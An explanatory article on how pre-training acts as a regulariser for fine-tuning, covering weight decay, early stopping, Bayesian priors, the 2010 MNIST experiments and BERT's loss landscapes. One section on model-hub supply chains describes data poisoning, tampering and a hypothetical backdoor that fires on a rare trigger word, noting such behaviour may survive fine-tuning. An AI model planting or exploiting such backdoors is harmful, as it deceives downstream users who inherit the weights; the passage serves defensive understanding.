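# Pre-training as regularisation in language models, and the supply-chain risks of shared pretrained weights

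## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and overfitting

Pre-training means training a neural network on a large, general dataset before training it for a particular task. Language models are pre-trained on text, much of it from the public web, usually by predicting a missing word or the next one. BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, learned from 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, which Mialon (2022), in *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings*, equates to about 33,000 books. The trained network is saved to a file, which other people can load and train further on a much smaller dataset of their own. This further training is called fine-tuning.

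Fine-tuning works with far fewer examples than training from scratch because the pretrained weights limit how much a small dataset can change the model. Statisticians call this kind of limit regularisation. Few organisations can pay for pre-training, so most start from weights that somebody else published. This creates a supply chain in which they inherit any mistakes or hidden behaviour in those weights.

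A hypothetical team wants software that can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. It has about 3,700 pairs of sentences, each labelled "match" or "no match" by a person, and it downloads a pretrained model with about 355 million weights.

### Training, and how it goes wrong

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Give the network a pair of sentences and it multiplies and adds its way to a probability that they match. The loss measures how wrong that probability is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so an answer of 0.9 for the right label costs about 0.11 and a coin-flip 0.5 costs about 0.69. The training loss is the average over all $n$ examples:

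$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, $x_i$ for a pair of sentences and $y_i$ for its label. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

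Pre-training runs this procedure from random weights, while fine-tuning runs it from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can load and train further. Pre-training therefore affects fine-tuning only through the starting values of $w$. The team would typically replace the model's last layer with a small new one that outputs "match" or "no match", then train on its 3,700 pairs.

The team has roughly 96,000 weights for every labelled pair, and each label carries at most one bit of information, so overfitting is an obvious worry. A network that size can drive the training loss close to zero by fitting accidents that do not carry over to new examples, such as most training pairs that mention a certain company happening to be matches. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) writes the loss on new data as the training loss plus the generalisation gap, which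 is the difference between the two losses. The team cannot observe this gap directly, but it can estimate it by keeping some labelled pairs out of training and measuring the loss on those.

### The L2 penalty and early stopping

Regularisation is anything that restricts or biases which solution training reaches so that the model does better on new data. The textbook case is the L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

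$$L(w) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and practitioners choose it by trying several values on held-out data. The gradient of the extra term is $2\lambda w$, so each step becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Every step first shrinks all the weights by a fixed fraction, hence the other name, weight decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ the factor is 0.999, and a weight with no gradient from the data falls to about 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps. A weight stays large only if the examples keep giving it a reason to. (Many papers write $\lambda/2$ to get rid of the 2.)

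Xiao trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with and without the penalty. Without it, the network classified about 85.6% of its training images and 70.3% of the test images correctly. With it, training accuracy fell to about 80.7% and test accuracy rose to 76.4%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 15 points to about 4.

The reason weight decay works is not fully settled. The usual explanation is that small weights make a simpler function. But in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image networks that ended with the same training loss and weight size, yet differed in test error depending on the learning rate earlier in the run. They attribute the benefit to the way decay interacts with random noise in the gradient steps. Decay stops the loss from collapsing to zero, which preserves the noise, and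 the noise steers training towards solutions that generalise better.

In early stopping, the team measures the loss on its held-out pairs after each epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch where that loss was lowest, even though the training loss would have kept falling. This method adds no term to the training loss.

Stopping early turns out to be close to an L2 penalty in disguise, at least for least-squares regression, where the task is to fit a linear formula to data by minimising squared errors. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, started gradient descent at zero and made the steps so small that the path became a smooth curve in time $t$. They then compared the point at time $t$ with the penalised solution at $\lambda = 1/t$. Each method keeps only a fraction of what an unrestrained fit would find along each direction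 in the data. If $s$ measures how much the data vary along a direction, the fractions are

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\ \text{ for the penalty}, \qquad 1 - e^{-ts}\ \text{ for early stopping.}$$

With $t = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty keeps 91% of the unrestrained estimate along a direction with $s = 1$, and early stopping keeps almost 100%. Along a direction with $s = 0.01$, they keep 9.1% and 9.5%. Both methods suppress the directions in which the data vary least, where the unrestrained estimate is noisiest. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected error of the early-stopped estimate never exceeds 1.69 times that of the penalised one, whatever the stopping time. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends part of the connection to logistic regression, a simple classifier, but neither result covers a network with 355 million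 weights.

The least-squares argument starts from zero only for convenience. With any other starting point, the same formulas describe how far the solution has moved from that point. Fine-tuning starts at the checkpoint, so if the analogy holds, a short run is a bit like a penalty on moving away from the checkpoint.

### A penalty as a prior belief

There is a Bayesian way to read all this. Suppose that before seeing any labels the team held a belief about which weights are plausible, and wrote it as a probability distribution $p(w)$, the prior. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after seeing the data $D$ are those that minimise

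$$-\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

With the logarithmic loss above, the first term is $n$ times the training loss. If the prior for every weight is a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau$, the second term is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\tau$ plus a constant. Dividing by $n$ gives the L2 penalty again, with $\lambda = 1/(2n\tau)$. For a given $n$, a stronger penalty corresponds to a firmer belief that the weights lie near zero. With the same prior, $\lambda$ is a hundred times smaller for 370,000 pairs than for 3,700. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (2024) gives the same correspondence for the weight decay built into PyTorch, a standard library for training networks.

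The ordinary L2 penalty acts as a prior centred on zero, which is an odd choice when fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) instead penalises distance from the pretrained weights, and reports that this is much more effective for fine-tuning image models. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) also learned the shape of the prior from pre-training, so that it allows more movement in some directions than in others. On an image-classification task, this beat a prior with the same centre that allowed equal movement in every direction.

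Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also object to ordinary fine-tuning, which adds no such term. They argue that with a perfect optimiser, the final solution should not depend on the starting point unless the loss has several equally good minima. So a starting point can act as a regulariser only because a network's loss has many such minima, or because training stops before the weights have moved far. Experiments in 2010, described in the next section, tested this idea directly.

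### Regularising pre-training itself

Pre-training as regularisation is easy to confuse with regularisation during pre-training. A laboratory can apply weight decay while it pre-trains a model, to change how the model fits the pre-training corpus. This is separate from the way the finished checkpoint later constrains someone else's fine-tuning.

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In a separate step called weight decay, it subtracts a small multiple of the weight itself. Because of the rescaling, this is not equivalent to adding an L2 term to the loss. A decay setting of 0.1 has become the default. A model that sees each piece of text about once has little chance to overfit, which is the problem weight decay is usually meant to prevent. Xiao trained four language models of 151 million weights and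 found that training and test loss stayed close together in all of them. The final test loss was 2.980 with neither an L2 term nor weight decay, 2.975 with an L2 term and 2.952 with weight decay alone.

Weight decay helps, though apparently by raising the effective learning rate rather than by reducing overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found almost no generalisation gap even without decay. Decay keeps the weights smaller, so each training step is larger relative to them. When the researchers removed decay and adjusted the learning rate to match, the loss followed the same curve at full numerical precision. At lower precision, some runs without decay broke down.

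This changes when a laboratory runs short of text and has to repeat it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that models trained on repeated data eventually overfit, and that the best weight decay for such training is 30 times standard practice. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut its fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%, but increased the loss in single-epoch training. The problem is likely to become more common because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of text.

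Weight decay during pre-training also affects later fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different decay settings and fine-tuned each on twelve tasks. In one group of one-billion-weight models, trained on 140 tokens (word pieces) per weight, the default setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, 2.609, while settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.621 and 2.706. But after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with higher loss performed clearly better. A team that chooses a checkpoint by its published pre-training loss may therefore pick the wrong one. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models, or much longer training, the lower loss may matter more.

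### What the team downloads

The team gets its model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download model files. What arrives is a folder, or repository, with several parts:

- The weights, by far the largest part. At four bytes each, 355 million of them take up about 1.4 gigabytes.
- A configuration file, which gives the number of layers, their width and so on. Software needs it to know where each weight goes.
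- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Change the tokenizer and the same weights receive different input.
- A chat template, if the model is for conversation. It wraps each message in markers that show who wrote it. The team's sentence classifier has no use for one.
- Sometimes program code, for designs that the standard loading software does not support. This code runs on the team's own machine.

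Most repositories also carry a model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model.

Many models on a hub are derived models, made from an earlier base model. The simplest kind is a fine-tuned model, which has a complete new set of weights in the same layout as the base model's. An adapter is much smaller. LoRA, the common kind, leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which has about a million weights, a rank-8 adapter has 16,384, or 1.6% as many. An adapter cannot be used without its base model, so a user may depend on two publishers.

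A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. The models must share a layout, and they usually share a base model. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the team's model would shrink to about 180 megabytes. Because rounding alters nearly every number, nobody could tell from a byte-for-byte comparison with the original whether anything else had changed.

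These steps can follow one another. For example, one company publishes a base model, a second group fine-tunes it, a hobbyist merges the result with a related model, and a fourth person quantises the merged model and uploads the file that the team finds. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that nobody yet has a reliable way to certify that a model's safety training survives merging, quantisation or further fine-tuning.

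Attackers can target many points along this chain. Besides the weights, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tokenizers, adapters, prompt templates and loading code among the targets, and malicious code can do damage before the model processes any text. Tampering means changing any of these files without authority after their maker has finished them. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data, so an honest publisher can release a poisoned model without knowing it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the team's classifier might answer "match" whenever a certain rare word occurs, but score normally on held-out pairs without that word. Provenance is the record of who made a model, from which base model, with which data and by which steps. For the quantised file above, it would have to cover at least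 four publishers and the related model that was merged in.

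## Early experiments that separated regularisation from easier optimisation

It is not obvious why pre-training, which changes only the starting weights, improves a model's performance on new examples. It might make the training loss easier to minimise, or it might lead to solutions that generalise better even though they fit the training examples no better, and possibly worse.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) used months of computing time to try to separate the regularisation effect of pre-training from its effect on optimisation. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* extended *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Erhan, Manzagol and colleagues, 2009), which had found signs of both effects.

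### Pre-training one layer at a time

Before 2006, researchers had little success training deep networks unless the network had a specialised design, such as the convolutional layers common in image recognition. The solution was to train the layers one at a time without labels, then train the whole network on the labelled task.

Erhan and colleagues used two versions of this method. In the denoising auto-encoder version, they blank out a random subset of an image's pixels and train one layer to turn the damaged image into a code from which the original can be rebuilt. They then fix that layer and train a second layer on its output in the same way. The other version replaces the auto-encoder with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple probabilistic model of the input. In both versions, they then add an output layer and fine-tune the whole network on the labels.

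Most of the experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Pre-training used the same images as fine-tuning, without the labels, so any benefit had to come from what the network had learned about those images. BERT's pre-training, by contrast, brings in billions of words from outside the fine-tuning data.

### Three explanations

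One explanation was that pre-training helps by making the weights larger. Random starting weights are usually very small, and gradient descent may work better from larger ones. If so, any random numbers with the right spread would work as well as pre-training.

The optimisation explanation was that pre-training gives gradient descent starting weights from which it can reach a lower training loss. The network would then do better on new data because it had fitted the training data better.

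If pre-training acts as a regulariser, it restricts which solutions training can reach, which should lower the test error while leaving the training error higher, or at least no lower. Easier optimisation should lower the training error, so measuring both errors can help to separate the two explanations. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that both effects can operate together, so a single comparison may only show which is stronger.

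### Basins of attraction as a prior

The regularisation explanation has to account for how a starting point can restrict anything once training is under way. Erhan and colleagues answer with basins of attraction. A basin is the region of weight space from which gradient descent ends at the same minimum. Suppose the basins $R_1, R_2, \dots$ together fill the space of allowed weights, and basin $R_k$ has volume $v_k$. Random weights land in it with probability $r_k$, and pretrained weights with probability $\pi_k$. The two ways of starting then correspond to two priors:

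$$P_{\text{random}}(w) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[w \in R_k]\,\frac{r_k}{v_k}, \qquad P_{\text{pretrained}}(w) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[w \in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[w \in R_k]$ equals 1 if the weights lie in basin $R_k$ and 0 otherwise, so each sum keeps only the term for the basin that contains $w$. Dividing by the volume spreads the probability evenly across the basin. As with the L2 penalty, the regularisation term is the negative logarithm of the prior, $-\log P(w)$.

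In a hypothetical example with two basins, each of volume 1, one basin leads to a solution that overfits and the other to a solution that generalises. If random weights land in the generalising basin 1% of the time, its penalty is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, and the overfitting basin's penalty is about 0.01. If pretrained weights land in the generalising basin 90% of the time, its penalty falls to about 0.1 and the overfitting basin's rises to about 2.3.

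This penalty affects training only through the choice of starting basin. It is flat inside each basin, so it contributes nothing to the steps of gradient descent, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks the weights at every step. In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) describe pre-training as an infinite penalty on solutions outside a particular region.

Erhan and colleagues warn that the formula is "just an illustration". They cannot calculate $\pi_k$ or $v_k$ for a real network, and the basins shift with the training data. The formula shows how a starting point could act as a regulariser, but it doesn't establish that one does.

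It also relies on training staying in the basin where it began. The researchers suggest this happens because weights grow during training. Their networks used sigmoid units, which map any input to a value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid is nearly straight around zero and curves further out, so a network with small weights is almost linear and becomes more strongly curved as the weights grow. The loss then has more peaks, troughs and plateaus, which make it harder for gradient descent to move far. Pre-training enlarges the weights before fine-tuning begins, so much of the parameter space may already be out of reach by then.

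### Depth, luck and where training ends

The networks had one to five hidden layers between the input and the output. For most of the MNIST work, the researchers tried many combinations of settings, each with ten random seeds, and chose the combination that did best on held-out images. They then trained up to 400 more networks with those settings, each from a different seed. Earlier papers had used one or a few seeds, which makes it hard to tell a better method from a lucky start.

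With pre-training, test error fell steadily as the networks went from one hidden layer to four. Without it, error rose after two layers, and the spread across random seeds widened sharply. The researchers could not train five-layer networks from random weights. They could with pre-training, though these networks performed worse than those with four layers.

They also tracked how the networks changed during training. They compared outputs rather than weights, because shuffling the units in a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes. At successive points in training, they joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one list of numbers, then plotted the resulting paths in two dimensions. Fifty networks with pretraining and fifty without it began in different regions and stayed there. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more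 alike during training, while the others drifted apart.

Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances, so the plots are weak evidence for literal basins. However, images of the weights were consistent with the plots. Even after 7.5 million fine-tuning steps, the pretrained weights looked much the same, and the first layer changed least.

### Five experiments on the competing explanations

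To test the explanation based on scale, Erhan and colleagues pre-trained a network and recorded the distribution of the weights in each layer. They then drew each starting weight for a new network independently from the distribution for its layer. This kept the overall sizes of the pretrained weights but removed the pattern among them. The table gives the mean test error on MNIST and the standard deviation across seeds.

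| Hidden layers | Ordinary random weights | Random weights with the pretrained distribution | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.41% ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.77% ± 0.10 | 1.69% ± 0.11 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

With one layer, matching the distribution made the results slightly worse. With two layers, it may have helped a little, but the improvement was smaller than the spread between seeds and much smaller than the improvement from pre-training. The benefit of pre-training therefore depends on how the weights relate to each other. That benefit is modest in absolute terms. With one layer, pre-training reduced the error from 1.81% to 1.41%, or about 40 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images.

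The second experiment compared training loss with test loss after every epoch, for 400 networks with pre-training and 400 without. At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had lower test loss. Better optimisation alone would not produce this smaller generalisation gap. With two or three hidden layers, the pretrained networks also ended with higher training loss, as the regularisation explanation predicts.

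In one-layer networks, pre-training led to a lower training loss, which looks like easier optimisation. Erhan and colleagues concede that their regularisation hypothesis does not explain this result. They suggest, but did not test, an additional hypothesis that some information about the label is lost at each pretrained layer, so deeper networks have more trouble fitting the labels.

Next they varied the layer width from 25 to 800 units. Pre-training helped wide networks and harmed narrow ones. Regularisation would explain this, since a narrow network is already restricted and restricting it further can leave it with too little capacity. A method that only made optimisation easier should not do harm. The researchers suggest that pre-training makes a narrow layer represent mainly the largest variations among the images, which may have little to do with which digit is shown.

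The fourth experiment retested the best existing evidence for the optimisation explanation. In 2007, Yoshua Bengio and others had found that pre-training lowered training error in networks whose top layer was cut to 20 units. They had cut it because a large top layer can fit the training set almost perfectly whatever the layers beneath it do, which hides differences in how well those layers have learned. But they had also used early stopping, a regulariser that affects the training error a network reaches. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the test and let training run on, the pretrained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error. Early stopping had probably halted the networks without pre-training before they got far towards their minima.

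Finally, the researchers tested whether an ordinary penalty on the weights could have the same effect as pre-training. They tried the L2 penalty and the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. A small penalty could help a little on MNIST, but far less than pre-training. One would expect this if pre-training carries information about the images, because a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero contains none.

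On MNIST, then, the regularisation explanation comes out well ahead, with the one-layer networks as the main exception.

### When the data never run out

An ordinary regulariser, such as an L2 penalty with a fixed prior, matters less as the amount of training data grows. If pre-training worked the same way, its advantage should shrink too.

Erhan and colleagues tested this with InfiniteMNIST, which makes new digits by randomly stretching and bending the originals. Some networks trained with labels for 10 million steps, while others pre-trained for 2.5 million steps and then trained with labels for 7.5 million. The researchers measured the error on each new block of examples before training on it.

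The advantage of pre-training did not fade, while the best strength for the L1 and L2 penalties on this data was zero, as the standard account predicts.

They then measured the error of one-layer networks, with and without pre-training, on all 10 million examples used to train them. The pretrained network had lower error throughout, the opposite of the result for deeper networks on MNIST. This looks like evidence of easier optimisation, but the two explanations are hard to separate when training has a steady supply of new examples. Each gradient step is then an unbiased estimate of the step that would reduce error on new data, so training and test error converge, leaving almost no generalisation gap for a regulariser to close.

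The researchers explain their results by the basin in which the weights settle. If the weights settle early, the first examples have an outsized influence that no amount of later data can undo. In this sense, a network can overfit to the beginning of an endless stream of data. Pre-training determines the basin before training on labelled examples begins.

They checked this by replacing one million of the 10 million examples at a time. For each block, they trained ten networks, each on a different random draw of those million examples, and measured how much the networks' outputs differed on a fixed test set. Early examples had a large influence, but so did the last ones, because the learning rate never fell. Pretrained networks varied less, and even their first labelled examples had less effect than the first examples seen by a randomly initialised network.

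This evidence is weaker than the rest because the main InfiniteMNIST comparison used a single random seed, against up to 400 for MNIST, and all the "new" digits are distortions of the same originals. Still, the result suggests that whether pre-training counts as a regulariser depends on the definition. It counts in both settings if a regulariser is anything that biases training towards solutions that do better on new data. It counts only for the deeper MNIST networks if a regulariser must give up some fit to the training data for a smaller generalisation gap. Erhan and colleagues write that if pre-training is a regulariser, "it is certainly of a rather different kind", and they admit that the contradiction between the two sets of results appears unresolved.

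### What carries over to language models

The team with 3,700 sentence pairs starts from a model that learned all its layers together, from a huge body of text unrelated to the team's own data. The MNIST networks of 2010, by contrast, learned one layer at a time from the images they would later classify. A language model's success after fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to information that the team's data could not have supplied, and the MNIST experiments did not measure this effect.

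The proposed mechanism may not apply to modern language models either. It relies on sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, while these models mostly use units whose output keeps rising for large positive inputs. Erhan and colleagues also cautioned that other datasets might lead to different conclusions.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in *Representation Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that researchers no longer regard local minima as a serious problem. (Bengio and Courville also worked on the 2010 study.) Training usually stops before it reaches any point where the slope is zero, so it is too simple to think of each run as settling into its own local minimum. The chapter keeps a weaker version of the idea, in which pre-training may start the network in a region that it would not otherwise reach, perhaps because the gradients around that region are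 very noisy. This version fits the MNIST results just as well, and researchers can test part of it by measuring how far fine-tuning moves the weights, as they have since done for BERT.

The textbook also points out the practical drawback that pre-training has no equivalent of $\lambda$ to adjust, since the network either starts from pretrained weights or does not.

### Why the method fell out of use

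Layer-by-layer pre-training lost its main purpose once researchers learned to train deep networks without it. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) investigated why gradient descent from the standard random weights did so badly. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) replaced sigmoids with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With plenty of labelled data, these networks reached their best performance without pre-training.

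*Representation Learning* (2012), a survey by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, reports that pre-training brought little or no improvement on large labelled datasets when networks had good starting weights and suitable units and were trained for long enough. The survey interprets this as support for the idea that pre-training acts as a prior, which matters less when labels are abundant. This is hard to reconcile with the InfiniteMNIST study, which all three also worked on, where the advantage of pre-training persisted through millions of labelled examples. The random-weight networks of 2010 may have been badly set up. Pre-training would then have compensated for a fault that more data could not fix but better methods later removed.

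Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), reviewed results from several papers and concluded that pre-training still helped both optimisation and generalisation, even if it was no longer needed. Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), tested it on small colour photographs using rectified units and newer regularisation methods. It helped when unlabelled images greatly outnumbered labelled ones and did harm otherwise, which left little reason to use it for most image work. According to the textbook, newer methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, beat pre-training even on medium-sized datasets like MNIST.

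The exception was language, where pre-training survived. A simple way to feed words to a network is to give each one a long list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. Every word is then equally far from every other, so "cat" is no closer to "kitten" than to "invoice", and a small labelled dataset is poorly suited to teaching the network which words are similar. Unlabelled text is plentiful, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe pre-training once on billions of words, then reusing the result for tasks with far fewer labelled examples. At first researchers mostly reused the word representations, which form only the first layer of a network. BERT extended the reuse to nearly the whole network.

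## How fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights

The 2010 explanation relied on sigmoid units, which BERT does not use, but a simpler mechanism works without them. Gradient descent moves slowly in directions that the training examples barely constrain, as in least squares with early stopping, so a short fine-tuning run on a small dataset leaves much of the checkpoint roughly unchanged.

### A worked example with a quadratic loss

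Take a single direction in weight space and suppose that the training loss along it is a parabola:

$$L(w) = \frac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$$

The lowest point is at $w^*$, and the curvature $h$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The slope is $h(w - w^*)$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (1 - \eta h)(w_t - w^*)$$

Every step multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor. Starting from the checkpoint value $w_0$, the fraction of the distance to $w^*$ that training has covered after $t$ steps is

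$$1 - (1 - \eta h)^t$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $t = 100$, the results are:

| Curvature $h$ | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.997% |
| 1 | 63.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |

A quadratic loss over many weights splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives, and the formula applies along each one with its own $h$.

Curvature is low where changing the weights barely affects the loss on the training examples. As an extreme example, if the word "tonne" never occurs in the team's 3,700 pairs, the numbers that represent it in the model's first layer get no gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves them exactly as pre-training set them. If the team had trained from random weights, those numbers would still be random at the end, and the classifier could not interpret the word in a new sentence.

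The same slowness limits the damage from bad labels, because they shift the optimum most in the directions where training moves towards it most slowly. Suppose a few mislabelled pairs add 0.1 to the slope in every direction. Where the curvature is 10, this shifts the optimum by only 0.01. Where the curvature is 0.01, the optimum shifts by 10, but in 100 steps the weight covers only about 1% of that distance, or 0.1.

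Fine-tuning stays close to the checkpoint's weights whether or not those weights are good, so a hidden behaviour that the team's fine-tuning pairs don't cover may also survive.

### Where real fine-tuning differs

Unlike a parabola, a network's loss has curvature that changes as the weights move. It may not even have a finite $w^*$, because once the classifier gets every training pair right, it can usually keep lowering the logarithmic loss by becoming more confident.

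A bigger problem is the optimiser, which is usually AdamW or its close relative Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, note that in the early stages of training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(w))$$

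If each direction in the example were a single weight, the steep and shallow ones would now both move by 0.01 per step. A weak but consistent gradient moves a weight as fast as a strong one, so low curvature gives much less protection than before.

The small learning rate also limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights. In *Mixout*, Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) fine-tuned BERT with its makers' recommended settings of three epochs, batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. On 3,700 pairs, that is about 350 steps, so under the sign rule no weight could move by more than 0.007. For comparison, they drew the random weights of their new output layer with a standard deviation of 0.02. Fine-tuning may stay close to the pretrained weights as much because of cautious settings as because of the shape of the loss.

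The new output layer is an exception to all of this, since it has no pretrained values to stay close to.

### What happens to BERT's weights

In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on BERT-large, which has 345 million weights. One of their four datasets, MRPC, is very like the team's, with a few thousand sentence pairs labelled for whether they mean the same thing. RTE and MNLI are labelled for whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 for whether a film review is positive.

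Nobody can plot a loss over 345 million dimensions, so they plotted a flat slice through it. Call the starting weights $w_0$, the weights after training on the dataset of interest $w_1$, and the weights after training on some other dataset $w_2$. The height of the surface is

$$f(\alpha, \beta) = L\big(w_0 + \alpha(w_1 - w_0) + \beta(w_2 - w_0)\big)$$

after rescaling the second direction to the length of the first. Training starts at $\alpha = 0$ and ends at $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta = 0$ at both points. Hao and colleagues let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run from −4 to 4.

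On these plots, the fine-tuned models sat in much wider regions of low loss than the models trained from scratch. The loss also fell smoothly along the straight line from the checkpoint to the fine-tuned model. The loss surface was rougher when training started from random weights, and on MRPC the path crossed a region of higher loss.

They then tried to make BERT overfit by fine-tuning it on MRPC for 20 epochs beyond the usual five. The error on held-out pairs stayed about the same, and the weights ended up not far from where they had been after five epochs. This result comes from one small dataset, but it fits the quadratic example, where five times as many steps raise the distance covered at curvature 0.01 from 1% to only about 5%.

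Fine-tuned BERT also tended to reach a lower training loss than the network trained from scratch, even though that network trained for eight or 16 epochs instead of three to five. In the 2010 experiments, the evidence for regularisation was a lower test error despite a higher training loss. By that standard, pre-training also helps BERT's optimisation. Hao and colleagues also write that a network trained from scratch can reach a comparable training loss and still do badly on new data, as we would expect if pre-training regularises. Pre-training probably has both effects. The comparison is a little unfair to training from scratch, because Hao and colleagues kept most of the settings that suit fine-tuning.

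To find out which layers mattered, they reset eight of the 24 layers in each fine-tuned model to their pretrained values. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out examples.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Bottom eight layers reset | Middle eight reset | Top eight reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.54 | 86.73 | 84.71 | 32.85 |
| RTE | 75.45 | 73.29 | 70.04 | 47.29 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 93.69 | 93.12 | 59.29 |
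| MRPC | 90.20 | 87.99 | 80.15 | 78.17 |

Undoing the fine-tuning in the bottom third of the network lowers scores by about two points at most, and slightly improves the MNLI score. Undoing it in the top third lowers MNLI accuracy to the level of guessing among three possible answers. On MRPC, however, the middle layers matter nearly as much as the top ones. The test cannot show whether the bottom layers hardly changed or changed in ways that didn't affect accuracy.

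### Do wide valleys explain anything?

Hao and colleagues suggest that the wide valleys help explain why fine-tuned BERT does well on new examples. The loss on new data should have roughly the same shape as the training loss, shifted a little. A small shift barely raises the loss in a wide valley but can raise it a lot in a narrow one. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) makes a related case for classifiers. In a sharp minimum, the boundary between two classes runs close to some training examples, so a slight change in the weights puts those examples on the wrong side.

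The objection is that the width of a valley depends on how the weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed this for rectified linear units. Take a unit with one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, so that it contributes

$$b \cdot \max(0, ax)$$

Multiplying $a$ by 100 and dividing $b$ by 100 leaves the unit's contribution unchanged for every input $x$. But if both weights were originally 1, adding 0.01 to $b$ would have changed the contribution by 1% before the rescaling, and doubles it afterwards. The two networks make identical predictions, so they generalise equally well, but the rescaled one is in a much sharper minimum. Dinh and colleagues could make the minimum arbitrarily sharp this way. BERT's units are not exactly rectifiers, but its attention layers allow the same rescaling because they multiply pairs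 of weight matrices together.

One answer is to correct for scale before measuring flatness. Hao and colleagues did this for plots along a single direction, and the fine-tuned minima still looked flatter. Their two-dimensional plots are less reliable for comparing flatness, because one unit on the axis is the total distance the weights moved during training, which differs between fine-tuning and training from scratch.

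Even with a correction, it is unclear how well flatness predicts performance on new data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that suitably chosen measures of flatness correlate well with generalisation. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, warns that different definitions of flatness can lead to very different conclusions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that models trained on synthetic tasks could generalise perfectly in sharp minima as well as flat ones, depending on the shape of the boundary they had to learn. The width of BERT's valleys is therefore rather weak evidence about why it generalises.

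### Fine-tuned models that share a basin

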